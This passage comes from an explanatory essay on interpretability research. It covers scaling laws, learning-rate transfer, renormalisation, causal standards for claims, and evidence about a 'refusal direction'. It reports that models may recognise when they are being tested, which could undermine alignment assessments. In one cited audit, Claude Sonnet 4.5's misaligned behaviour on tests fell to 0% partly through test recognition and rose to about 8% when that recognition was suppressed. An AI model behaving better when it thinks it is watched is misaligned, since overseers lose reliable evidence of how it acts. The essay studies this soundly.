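None of the four arguments derives the models' good behaviour from an account of their mechanisms. The alignment assessment can include evidence from activations, as it did for some earlier Claude models, but only as one kind of evidence among several. Together the arguments can justify "very unlikely" only if they would not all fail for the same reason. A model that recognises tests could undermine both the assessment and the favourable experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

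METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

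Their agreement therefore did not depend on anyone's understanding of what the models compute. An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited also weakens as models become more capable, whereas a well-tested explanation of why a model behaves safely might not. The review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues judged only the written argument in Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine the models.

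## Why does complete access to a network not close the gap with physics?

Anthropic's researchers can read every weight and activation in their models and rerun any experiment exactly. Anyone can do the same with an open model such as Llama. Physicists have no such access. Those at Fermilab could not look inside a muon, so they used the positrons given off by decaying muons to infer how the muons' spin turned. Neural network researchers have better access but make weaker predictions, which seems odd.

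Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, answer that the obstacle is complexity, not opacity. Researchers know a network's layout, its training data, the loss that training reduces and the rule that changes the weights. In the simplest case the rule is

new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of each step. Nothing in this process is hidden. But billions of weights affect one another at every step, and nobody has a simple description of the data.

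Simon and colleagues compare this to a fluid in a pipe. Physicists know the equations but find it extremely hard to calculate the path of a turbulent flow. They can still predict whether the flow will be turbulent by calculating a single quantity, the Reynolds number:

Re = density × speed × pipe diameter / viscosity

Water moving at 10 centimetres a second through a pipe 1 centimetre wide has a Reynolds number of about 1,000, and the flow is smooth. At 1 metre a second, the Reynolds number is about 10,000 and the flow is normally turbulent.

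Simon and colleagues want a theory of neural networks that works in a similar way, which they call learning mechanics. It would describe how training proceeds and predict coarse quantities, such as a network's average error. It would aim for accurate predictions in typical cases rather than guarantees for the worst case. Parts of the theory already exist, and two of them give the kind of numerical forecast that physicists make.

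### Forecasting a large model's loss

Among language models of similar design, the loss (the average error in predicting the next token) falls smoothly as the amount of data, the size of the network or the computing power increases. For data, the usual formula, called a scaling law, is

L(D) = L∞ + A / D^α

where D is the number of training tokens and L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however much data the model gets because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find L∞, A and α by fitting the formula to small models.

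Suppose that models trained on 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens have losses of 3.000, 2.631 and 2.398. The first tenfold increase in data lowered the loss by 0.369 and the second by 0.233, which is 63% as much. If that ratio holds, the next increase should lower the loss by 0.147, so a model trained on a billion tokens should have a loss of 2.251. Nguyen writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that scaling laws like this have held across many orders of magnitude, and that researchers use them to estimate a large model's final loss before training it.

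The forecast depends on the form of the equation. The losses in the example fit α = 0.2 and L∞ = 2. Leaving out L∞ and drawing a straight line through the same three points on a logarithmic plot would give an exponent of about 0.05 and predict a loss of about 1.5 at a trillion tokens, which is below the irreducible minimum of 2. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that in practice this omission can easily make the exponent too small by more than a factor of two.

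They also trained transformers to predict random walks, which are sequences of random steps between points. Power laws fit these models' losses nearly as well as those of models trained on natural language, and sometimes better. So a good fit is weak evidence of what a model has learned.

A scaling law can also miss changes that matter, because the loss is an average. If one token in 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, a large improvement of 1 nat on those tokens lowers the average loss by only 0.0001 nats.

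### Transferring a learning rate

If the learning rate is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, training is slow. Engineers usually find a good value by trial and error, which is very expensive for a large model. They would prefer to find it on a narrow network, with few neurons in each layer, and calculate the value for a wide one:

η = η₀ × width^c

Here η₀ comes from experiments on the narrow network and c comes from theory.

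A neuron that adds up the outputs of n others has n weights, and a common type of training rule changes each weight by roughly η in one step. If these changes mostly push the same way, the neuron's total input changes by about n × η. Doubling the width would double this change unless η were halved, so c is −1 for this kind of layer. If the best learning rate at a width of 256 is 0.008, the best at 8,192, which is 32 times as wide, should be 0.008/32 = 0.00025.

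The full theory considers networks of infinite width, much as the ideal gas law assumes an infinite number of particles but describes real gases well. According to Simon and colleagues, under every workable choice of exponents in this limit, the network's internal features either stay as they were before training or adapt to the data. Most tasks require the features to adapt, and this determines the exponents. In an experiment on transformers of different widths, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant with these exponents, whereas it fell as the networks got wider under the standard rules.

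The theory does not fully explain why transfer works so well for real networks, whose widths are far smaller than the number of training examples. Transfer is useful only if the best setting stops changing at a width small enough for engineers to test, and an argument about infinite width does not establish when that happens. The theory also does not predict η₀, which has to be found by experiment, like the fine structure constant in the Standard Model.

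Both methods predict how well a network will learn, and an engineer can use them without knowing what a single neuron does. A mechanistic explanation, however, is supposed to show how a particular network gets a particular answer. Learning mechanics therefore shows that complete access can support precise predictions, but leaves open whether it can do so for mechanisms.

### Can a theory fix a value in advance?

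One proposed cause of the gap is that interpretability has no theory like quantum electrodynamics, which physicists can use to calculate the coefficients for the electron's magnetism before anyone measures it. Nguyen observes that AI researchers usually explore first and explain afterwards, so their results rarely confirm a prediction.

Some measurements of real networks do roughly match a simple calculation with no fitted constants. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature s, each training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs. If s is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the bottom and lands further away than before. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is a curvature of 200. Simon and colleagues describe experiments on image classifiers of three designs, trained on all their data at every step. In each, the largest curvature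 of the loss rose to about 2/η and then stayed near it. But theorists worked out why this happens in real networks only after others had observed it, and they still cannot predict how fast the curvature of a realistic network will rise.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculated the exponent of a scaling law from properties of the text. They measured two things:

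- The correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as 1/n^β.
- The uncertainty about the next token that further context could remove falls roughly as 1/n^γ, where n is the number of tokens already taken into account.

In a sample of P tokens, the measured correlations have random noise of about 1/√P, and a model can learn only from correlations larger than this noise. The greatest useful distance n is therefore where 1/n^β equals 1/√P, which gives n = P^(1/(2β)). Substituting this into 1/n^γ shows that the reducible part of the loss should fall as 1/P^(γ/(2β)), so α = γ/(2β).

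| Text | γ | β | Predicted α |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

The trained models' exponents agreed with these predictions over most of the range that Cagnetta and colleagues tested. The WikiText prediction is not very precise. It implies that ten times as much data removes 28% of the reducible loss, but anything from 23% to 32% is within the stated error.

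The prediction is also not fully independent of the results it is tested against, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models, which the theory is meant to predict. Nobody can measure γ directly, because there are too many possible sequences of words to count. They reduce this worry by showing that quite different kinds of model give the same γ. They tested the theory at distances of a few tens of tokens, while the largest commercial models can take in 100,000 or more.

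Researchers have also calculated a few values from the mechanism of a single network, such as ARC's error rate of 1 in 13,000 for a network with 10 weights. Theories that predict specific values therefore exist, but they apply to averages or to tiny networks. Saying that large models lack such a theory mostly restates the gap, and the other proposed causes are attempts to explain why they lack one.

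### Claims about meaning

Simon and colleagues suggest that interpretability is still largely qualitative because functions that are meaningful to people are hard to express in mathematics. Their example is telling dogs from cats from pixel values. Engineers train networks for such tasks because they cannot write down the formula. A claim that a feature represents deception has the same problem, since people may disagree about which passages are deceptive. Even the word "feature" is ambiguous. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, point out that researchers use it both for a property of the data and for the part of a network that represents the property.

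Past results partly support this explanation. Researchers have obtained numbers from mechanisms that deal with brackets, modular addition, permutations and the largest number in a list, all of which have exact definitions. However, most of the networks studied were also very small, which may be the real reason researchers could obtain those numbers.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's line-breaking mechanism counts the characters in a line, a quantity with an exact definition, yet Gurnee and colleagues did not predict how much "@@" would disrupt the count. In a large model, an exact definition was evidently not enough to yield a numerical prediction. A numerical test is possible even when the definition is vague. Tigges and colleagues described neurons in ordinary words and could still measure how much of the damage from ablating a neuron the description would undo.

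### Redundancy and differences between training runs

Some parts of a network can take over when others fail, as the backup name movers in GPT-2 do, which makes ablations hard to interpret. A network may also use several mechanisms for what looks like one task. Rai and colleagues found a few pairs of task versions where the circuit for each version did not work on the other. These pairs occurred in the indirect object task in all three models and in the task about boxes in Qwen. This is good evidence for multiple mechanisms but only indirect evidence for redundancy, because the circuits may do different jobs instead of duplicating one another.

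Redundancy also cannot be the main cause of the gap, because it is unrelated to the random-looking remainders that weakened Gross and colleagues' proofs and to the many strong connections that stopped ARC's researchers in a network with 432 weights.

Differences between training runs are a more obvious contrast with physics. Every electron has the same magnetic moment, so Fan and colleagues could measure one electron and draw a conclusion about all of them. Two networks that differ only in their random starting weights can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs, as Li and colleagues found with strings of brackets.

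Other results are more consistent. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage of training at which a language model chooses the correct one of two names less often than chance. The paper covers nine training runs of a 160-million-parameter model. Three runs varied the random seed, three the order of the data and three the starting weights. All nine went through the stage, and accuracy averaged 27.7% at the lowest point. In every run, replacing the second occurrence of the repeated name with a different name made the model favour the correct answer more.

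The size of the effect was much less consistent. The lowest accuracy was 14.7% in one run and 36.3% in another, and changing the name had more than twice as much effect in some runs as in others. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes a similar pattern in four training runs, where the models' large-scale internal structure was strikingly alike but differed in detail for reasons that remain unexplained.

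Some of the apparent variety comes from the choice of coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* tests whether the rotation between two copies of Pythia-70m is completely random. In d dimensions, a random rotation should be a distance of about √(2d) from no rotation. For this model's 512 dimensions, that is 32, and the measured distance was within 0.1% of it. This agreement is weaker evidence of complete randomness than it appears, because almost every rotation in so many dimensions is about this far from no rotation.

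Simon and colleagues collect evidence that similarity between networks is widespread. For instance, image generators of different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. They acknowledge that some of the apparent similarity depends on how researchers measure it.

Variation between training runs limits how far an explanation of one network applies to another, but it does not explain why researchers find even a single network with fixed weights so hard to understand.

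### New models and research incentives

Electrons have the same properties now as when physicists began studying them more than a century ago, while AI companies replace their models every few months. Nguyen, of Google DeepMind, argues that AI theorists are always trying to explain something that keeps changing, because the field creates the things it studies and each generation of models brings new abilities and new ways to fail.

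This must make some extra work for researchers, and an account of Claude 3.5 Haiku may be out of date by the time anyone replicates it. But researchers can still study old models. GPT-2 small has not changed since its release in 2019, yet seven years later researchers still disagree about how faithful its indirect object circuit is, and they have not explained the rest of the network.

Nguyen also blames incentives. Engineers can improve a system by adjusting it until its benchmark score rises, without knowing why the adjustments work. In medicine, practical and ethical limits prevent this kind of rapid trial and error. The success of scaling has further weakened the incentive to understand models, because adding data and computing power often improves a model whether or not anyone understands it. Nguyen does not think this is inevitable. In earlier decades, when enlarging a model did not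 reliably help, theory had a larger role in guiding AI research.

Nguyen supports this with argument and history instead of measurements. Some of the field's habits fit the explanation. For example, random controls for probes take little effort but are still not routine, probably more because of custom than complexity.

Better habits would make existing claims more reliable, but they would not supply a theory. Incentives, new models and variation between runs all make the work harder, but they are not the only obstacles. ARC's researchers care more about explanation than benchmark scores, and they are still stuck on a small, fixed network with 432 weights. This is the best evidence for Simon and colleagues' answer.

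### What renormalisation could offer

Physicists also study systems with enormous numbers of interacting parts, but they can often predict large-scale behaviour because most small-scale details do not affect it. Nguyen notes that nobody has found comparable levels of description in neural networks, where it is often unclear whether to explain a behaviour by individual neurons, interactions between layers, the training process or the data.

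Renormalisation is a family of methods that physicists use to find which details matter at a given scale. They coarse-grain the system, which means averaging over its finest details, and then rewrite its equations in terms of what remains. Repeating these two steps gives a series of simpler descriptions. Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows with each repetition and irrelevant if it shrinks.

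A row of tiny magnets provides a simple example. Each magnet points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours. Let t be the correlation between neighbours, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that they always agree. If a physicist averages over every second magnet, the correlation between those that become neighbours is t². Starting from 0.9, repeated coarse-graining gives

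0.9 → 0.81 → 0.66 → 0.43 → 0.19 → 0.03

After five rounds, one magnet in 32 remains, and neighboring magnets in the remaining set are almost independent. The new description is much simpler but still describes the remaining magnets exactly.

In a flat sheet of magnets, however, the same procedure creates direct interactions between distant magnets. Physicists can drop those interactions to keep the description simple, but then it is no longer exact.

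Greenspan and colleagues, a group of physicists and AI safety researchers, want to develop similar methods for neural networks. Coarse-graining a network might mean merging related features or ignoring directions in which the activations hardly vary. There is already some sign of this in sparse autoencoders, where a small one may learn a single feature for scientists, while a larger one has separate features for Albert Einstein, Alan Turing and Maria Goeppert Mayer. The researcher would choose a behaviour to preserve and an acceptable error, and the method would return a shorter list of features, ranked by their effect on that behaviour.

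The most valuable result would be a limit on how much the neglected parts of a network can affect its behaviour. In Greenspan and colleagues' formulation, once the important features are fixed, changes to the rest should not alter the chosen behaviour by more than some amount ε. Suppose a measure of harmful behaviour is at 0.70, the danger level is 0.80 and ε is 0.05. The neglected parts could then raise the measure to at most 0.75, still below the danger level. Gross and colleagues needed a limit of this kind for the small remainders in their transformers, but had to assume the worst case instead.

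So far this is a research plan. Greenspan and colleagues propose to build a toy model for studying how features combine at different scales, and then a general tool for real networks. Most of the studies they cite use idealised networks, such as infinitely wide ones, or artificial data with a known hierarchy. Their clearest example from practical AI is the diffusion model, an image generator that starts with noise and adds progressively finer detail. They describe even this as only partly analogous to renormalisation in physics.

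The main obstacle is that nobody knows what should count as scale in a network. Physicists can order details by distance or energy, and in most physical systems nearby parts interact most strongly. In a language model, scale might mean the length of a passage, the amount by which activations vary in some direction, or a combination of such measures. Greenspan and colleagues expect that researchers will have to find the right measure largely by experiment.

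A poor choice of coarse-graining could discard something important. Physicists call a quantity dangerously irrelevant if it shrinks under coarse-graining but still affects large-scale behaviour, and Greenspan and colleagues warn that networks may contain such features. Training may create some of them, just as it can give importance to the small terms that ARC's algorithms leave out.

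## What should count as a validated explanation?

Greenspan and colleagues would let researchers decide how much error an explanation may contain. But researchers also disagree about what an explanation must do. Some accept one only if it identifies causes, while others would accept one that predicts correctly or helps people do a task.

A claim about refusal shows how these standards differ. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and some researchers think a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses. The main evidence comes from steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction to the activations to change what the model does.

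### Pearl's ladder

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want researchers to state their claims in the language of causal inference, the study of how data can support conclusions about cause and effect. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

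An associational question asks whether certain activations go together with refusal. Researchers label prompts by whether the model refuses, and check whether the activations h help to predict the outcome y:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

Refusal is decodable from a layer if a direction in that layer's activations predicts whether the model will refuse. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, because something earlier in the network may affect both the direction and the refusal. Suppose the model refuses 90% of the prompts on which the direction is active and 5% of the others. An earlier layer might detect harmful requests, activate the direction, and trigger the refusal by a separate route. If so, switching the direction on for harmless prompts would leave their refusal rate at 5%.

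An interventional question asks whether changing the activations changes refusal. Researchers set the activations to some value h̃, let the rest of the network run, and compare

p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y)

where "do" marks a change that the researcher imposes. A difference shows that intervening at this point changes refusal under the tested conditions. According to Joshi and colleagues, it does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will extend to new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

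A counterfactual question concerns a single case. For example, we might ask what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. We cannot answer such a question from averages. If steering raises the number of refusals on 100 jailbreak prompts from 20 to 60, it may have turned 40 harmful answers into refusals, or it may have turned 60 harmful answers into refusals and all 20 of the original refusals into harmful answers.

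For the simplest counterfactual claims about a model, a researcher can run the same prompt with and without a change to one activation, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision", which seems too strong for these simple cases. Their point is more convincing when the question is about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. Answering that requires a change that affects this recognition and nothing else. The answer also depends on what the researcher holds fixed, for instance whether backup heads are allowed to respond to the change.

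Evidence of the right kind can still fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. In a language model, researchers cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the data. Similarly, to learn whether a direction represents refusal or harmful subject matter, they need harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful ones that it answers.

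Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could interpret about half the claims as stronger than the evidence supports. They assigned verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to rungs of the ladder, but acknowledge that some of these verbs may simply be conventional. The count is therefore better evidence of loose wording than of false conclusions.

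A practical objection is that few studies could meet the full standard. Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual guarantees are "exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice". They also let the precision required by the causal standard depend partly on how the explanation will be used. A classifier only needs a representation that keeps two classes separable, and steering may only need the right group of directions, but editing one piece of knowledge requires isolating the individual element.

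### Forecasts or faithful steps

Li and colleagues, who forecast how networks would treat badly nested brackets, defend a standard that does not require an explanation to identify causes. They take the instrumentalist side of an old dispute in the philosophy of science. Realists think that terms such as "quark" and "gravity" refer to real things, while instrumentalists ask only that a theory predict observations, whether or not the things it mentions exist.

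Li and colleagues point out that geneticists learn a great deal from correlations, such as the one between red hair and tolerance of painkillers. Interventions can also mislead. The gene-editing tool CRISPR can activate p53, a tumour suppressor, so researchers who use it may unintentionally select cells in which p53 is defective, which is a serious problem if they are studying cancer.

An instrumentalist would test the refusal direction by measuring it on unaltered prompts and predicting which new jailbreaks the model will refuse. If the predictions were right, the instrumentalist would not care what happened when someone ablated the direction.

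As realists, Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a trained network contains an ideal explanation of how its learned internal structures turn inputs into outputs. They call this the ur-explanation. In their strict sense, a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. They compare a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's prophecy, which people can believe only for outside reasons, such as the oracle's past record.

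Each position has a weakness. Prediction alone does not distinguish explanations from other predictors. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a forecast based only on the training settings was better than one based on attention heads, but a setting such as the number of layers does not explain how a network checks brackets. Realists cannot check a candidate explanation against the ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ur-explanation is unique, but this is little help in choosing among the thousands of labellings that fitted Méloux and colleagues' small XOR network.

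Realists also have to assume that people can understand what they find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and present it as a conjecture. If it is false for some large model, nobody will be able to explain that model faithfully, but instrumentalists might still be able to forecast its behaviour.

### Combining several requirements

According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, an interpretation should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. This means that some test could prove it wrong, that it holds across repeated analyses and different kinds of input, and that researchers can use it to anticipate failures.

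The paper's main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. If every doctor in the training text is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron might detect doctors, which would be a bias, or men, which would not. Both interpretations fit the training text perfectly but make different predictions about sentences in which the doctor is a woman.

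The paper grades four families of methods. One is the concept bottleneck model, a network that must identify concepts chosen by experts, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and base its answer on them.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
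| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family of methods meets all three requirements. But the grades are for methods, and the same method can produce both good and bad claims. Attention patterns get the lowest grades in the table, yet Gurnee and colleagues used them to predict that the symbol "@@" would disrupt a model's line breaks, a prediction that could easily have failed. The table also omits patching and circuit analysis.

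Grading individual claims avoids this problem. *Verdicts*, an online guide, has five levels: proposed, causally suggestive, mechanistically supported, triangulated and validated. A claim is causally suggestive if ablating the mechanism does more damage than ablating random parts of the same size. A triangulated claim has support from methods that do not share the same weaknesses. A validated claim must also yield a new numerical prediction that researchers state in advance and then confirm, within limits that they have set out and tested. The overall grade depends on the weakest kind of evidence.

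By these rules, most published circuits are only causally suggestive, including the indirect object circuit as Wang and colleagues first evaluated it. *Verdicts* counts the account of modular addition as validated, which seems generous because Nanda and colleagues took the account's main numbers from the network instead of predicting them. The case shows that few explanations would meet the requirement if graders applied it strictly.

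### Explanatory virtues

When two explanations pass the same tests, researchers need another reason to prefer one. *Evaluating Explanations*, also by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, collects such reasons from the philosophy of science. It calls them explanatory virtues, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

| Virtue | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation makes the observed data probable |
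| Precision | It rules out many observations that might have occurred |
| Prior probability | It is plausible given what people already know |
| Descriptiveness and power | It accounts for observations one at a time |
| Co-explanation and unification | It connects observations that would otherwise seem separate |
| Consistency | It contains no contradictions |
| Simplicity | It needs few entities, or a short description or program |
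| Fruitfulness | It predicts data that nobody had when they proposed it |
| Falsifiability | It has consequences that people can test |
| Being hard to vary | No small change to it would be an improvement |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles |

Several of these have mathematical definitions. Co-explanation compares the probability that an explanation E gives to all the observations together with the product of the probabilities it gives to each one:

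log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

Suppose an explanation gives a 50% chance that the model will refuse a request in English, and the same chance that it will refuse the request in French. If the explanation also implies that one direction determines both outcomes, so that the model refuses both or neither, the chance of two refusals is 50%. It would be 25% if the outcomes were independent. Connecting the two cases therefore doubles the probability of two refusals, a gain of 1 bit for the explanation.

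An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves its fit by more than the edit adds to its complexity. Someone might rescue the refusal claim from a failed test by adding "except in role-play". An exception that takes 20 bits to state is worth adding only if it makes the data at least 2²⁰ (about a million) times as probable.

Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record when judged this way. Researchers select them for accuracy and simplicity, and one list of features has to account for every activation at a given layer, which gives them some co-explanation. But some features hardly affect the model's behaviour, so they act as free parameters. Researchers can also keep enlarging the list, which makes the explanation easy to vary.

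The usual measure of simplicity can mislead because it counts active features but ignores the length of the list they come from. Naming one feature takes 14 bits if the list has 16,384 entries and 20 bits if it has 1,048,576. Naming ten active features from the short list takes 140 bits, the same as naming seven from the long one, although the second description looks simpler because it has fewer features. *Evaluating Explanations* describes an alternative design that minimises the length of the whole description, which gives researchers a principled way to choose the size of the list.

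Circuit explanations do better on falsifiability but worse on unification, because researchers usually study one task at a time and have no general laws about which circuits to expect.

The list has no rule for weighing one virtue against another, and *Evaluating Explanations* describes the choice of a simplicity measure as an open problem. It is also unclear whether simplicity indicates truth in this field. Physicists have reason to trust simple laws because such laws have often been right. But training rewards a network for low error, whether or not its mechanism is simple, and Gross and colleagues found small remainders in their transformers' weights for which they had no short explanation.

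### Usefulness

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has largely stopped asking whether it has found the true mechanism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the team gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team now looks for the most useful contribution it can make to the safe development of advanced AI, and it measures progress with proxy tasks. A good proxy task has an objective result, and success on it should make researchers believe they are closer to their real goal.

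The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had fallen to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) emphasises that this simple steering was more effective than complex methods. The team therefore recommends starting with the simplest tools, such as prompts and probes, and inventing new ones only when those fail.

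The team also blames its earlier measures for slow progress. It spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately with fewer features. These scores improved, but nobody knew how much improvement was enough or what it would make possible. The team learned far more from its tests on harmful prompts, because those tests could give a negative result.

Joshi and colleagues reply that this approach depends on the kind of evidence it is meant to do without. Success on a proxy task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out mechanisms that would succeed on the proxy and fail at the goal. For example, treating the 8% figure as the rate at which the model would misbehave if it did not recognise tests requires an assumption about what the direction does inside the model. Subtracting it must have removed this recognition without also making the model less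 careful.

Others think that demanding near-term results would exclude the most important discoveries. One critic, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a researcher who worked on the sparse models in which Gao and colleagues traced circuits, argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on, and points to steady progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits.

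The two sides disagree less about validation than about how researchers should spend their time. The Google DeepMind team does not say that ambitious work should stop, and it accepts curiosity-driven projects if researchers limit the time and finish with a proxy task. But Newton's example does not help decide whether a particular explanation is correct. Scientists trusted his theory because its predictions succeeded, and a researcher who seeks full understanding still needs a test that the explanation could fail.

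### Biology as a model

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. Biologists divide a system into functions, find the parts that perform them, and revise their account as results come in. Sometimes they test the account by rebuilding the system.

Chris Olah and colleagues traced how neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, use about 50,000 parameters to combine simple lines into curves. To check whether the curve neurons were detecting particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial images. The neurons responded to curves regardless of their colour or whether the shapes were filled in. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand, following the algorithm they had described. This network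 responded to images much as the original did.

Kästner and Crook consider the rebuilt circuit a severe test, meaning one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. It was certainly a severe test of the claim that the described steps are enough to detect curves, but a less severe test of the claim that InceptionV1 uses those steps, because a different algorithm could also detect curves and produce similar responses.

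AI researchers have complete access to their networks and can also design networks that are easier to study. Kästner and Crook cite these advantages in answer to the objection that biologists do not understand the brain either. The advantages are a good reason to expect faster progress than in neuroscience, though ARC's difficulties with small networks show that they do not guarantee it.

Neuroscience may be more useful as a source of warnings. Hu and colleagues use its history to separate questions that interpretability researchers often run together:

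- Is a neuron, a feature or a whole population of neurons the right thing to study?
- Does the network use the information, or merely contain it?
- What does the part do with it?
- How do the parts depend on one another?
- What stays the same in other conditions and other networks?

They add that every answer depends on how the researcher made the measurement. For example, when neuroscientists briefly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song falls apart at once, so the region seems essential. But when they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers after a while. Silencing the region suddenly disturbs downstream circuits that normally receive its signals, while after permanent damage those circuits have time to adjust.

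Ablating part of a neural network resembles briefly silencing part of a brain. The weights stay fixed, so later layers cannot adapt to activations that training never prepared them for. The closest equivalent to permanent brain damage would be to remove the part and continue training. If the behaviour returned, the network might have learned a new way to produce it, so this experiment would not be conclusive either.

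### Is physics the wrong comparison?

*Evaluating Explanations* distinguishes sciences that look for general laws, such as physics, from sciences that describe particular things in ever more detail, such as biology. It argues that interpretability should move towards physics. Otherwise, it warns, cataloguing a model's features may be like naming all the beetles in a forest without learning how they evolved or interact. People who prefer biology as a model for interpretability often doubt that networks have laws like those of physics.

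Physics is more varied than this contrast suggests. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) point out that physicists often cannot explain large-scale phenomena, such as the shapes of galaxies, from first principles, even when they know the underlying laws. Physicists instead use approximate theories with values fitted to data. A claim about refusal in a large language model is more like a claim about the shape of a galaxy than like the calculation of the electron's magnetism.

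Gambhir and colleagues also argue that learned models are no different from traditional physical models "except in size", so scientists should ask the same questions of both. They exclude any network so large that it becomes a physical system in its own right. The largest language models may well be among the excluded networks, so the argument does not settle how researchers should study them.

The objection to using physics as the standard is therefore partly right. An account of why a model refuses requests can be scientific without matching measurements to twelve digits. But most of what critics ask for is not unique to physics. Medical researchers register their predictions in advance, and neuroscientists learned to correct for the number of places they look after a brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show activity. If biology were the model instead, people would expect less precision,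 but researchers would still need to state what result would count against their claims.

### Verdicts on the refusal direction

Different standards lead to different judgements of the evidence about refusal. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which steering induced refusal, which supports an interventional claim. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes a refusal feature that researchers found using chat-formatted text but that failed to generalise to web text, which counts against reproducibility. The problem may be the sparse autoencoders rather than the direction, since the original study's title describes them as "highly dataset dependent". An instrumentalist would reserve judgement until someone used the direction to forecast refusals. A pragmatist would want to know whether the direction is more effective than a well-written prompt.

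Two possible results of further tests illustrate the differences. Adding or removing the direction might reliably switch refusal on and off, even though its normal activity does not predict which jailbreaks will succeed. Or its normal activity might predict this accurately, but changing the direction has no effect on refusal.

| Standard | Steers but does not forecast | Forecasts but does not steer |
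|---|---|---|
| Causal inference | Supports an effect of intervention, not a unique mechanism | Supports only the claim that refusal is decodable |
| Instrumentalism | Fails | Passes |
| Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive | Does not anticipate failures | Gives no cause to correct |
| Explanatory virtues | Accurate but not fruitful | Fruitful, but not a mechanistic explanation |
| Usefulness | Passes if the task is to control the model | Passes if the task is to monitor it |
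| Principles from neuroscience | The direction matters, but its role is unknown | The model contains the information but may not use it |

Both outcomes are realistic. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2's MLP that changed the output even though the model apparently does not use it. Agarwal and colleagues located a decision in Phi-4 but could hardly steer it.

Developers could detect successful jailbreaks with a direction that only predicts them, or reduce harmful answers with a direction that only steers the model. But saying that a direction "controls refusal" suggests that a model cannot determine whether to refuse without it. Neither successful prediction nor successful steering would establish this, because a jailbreak might produce a harmful answer through a mechanism that doesn't involve the direction.
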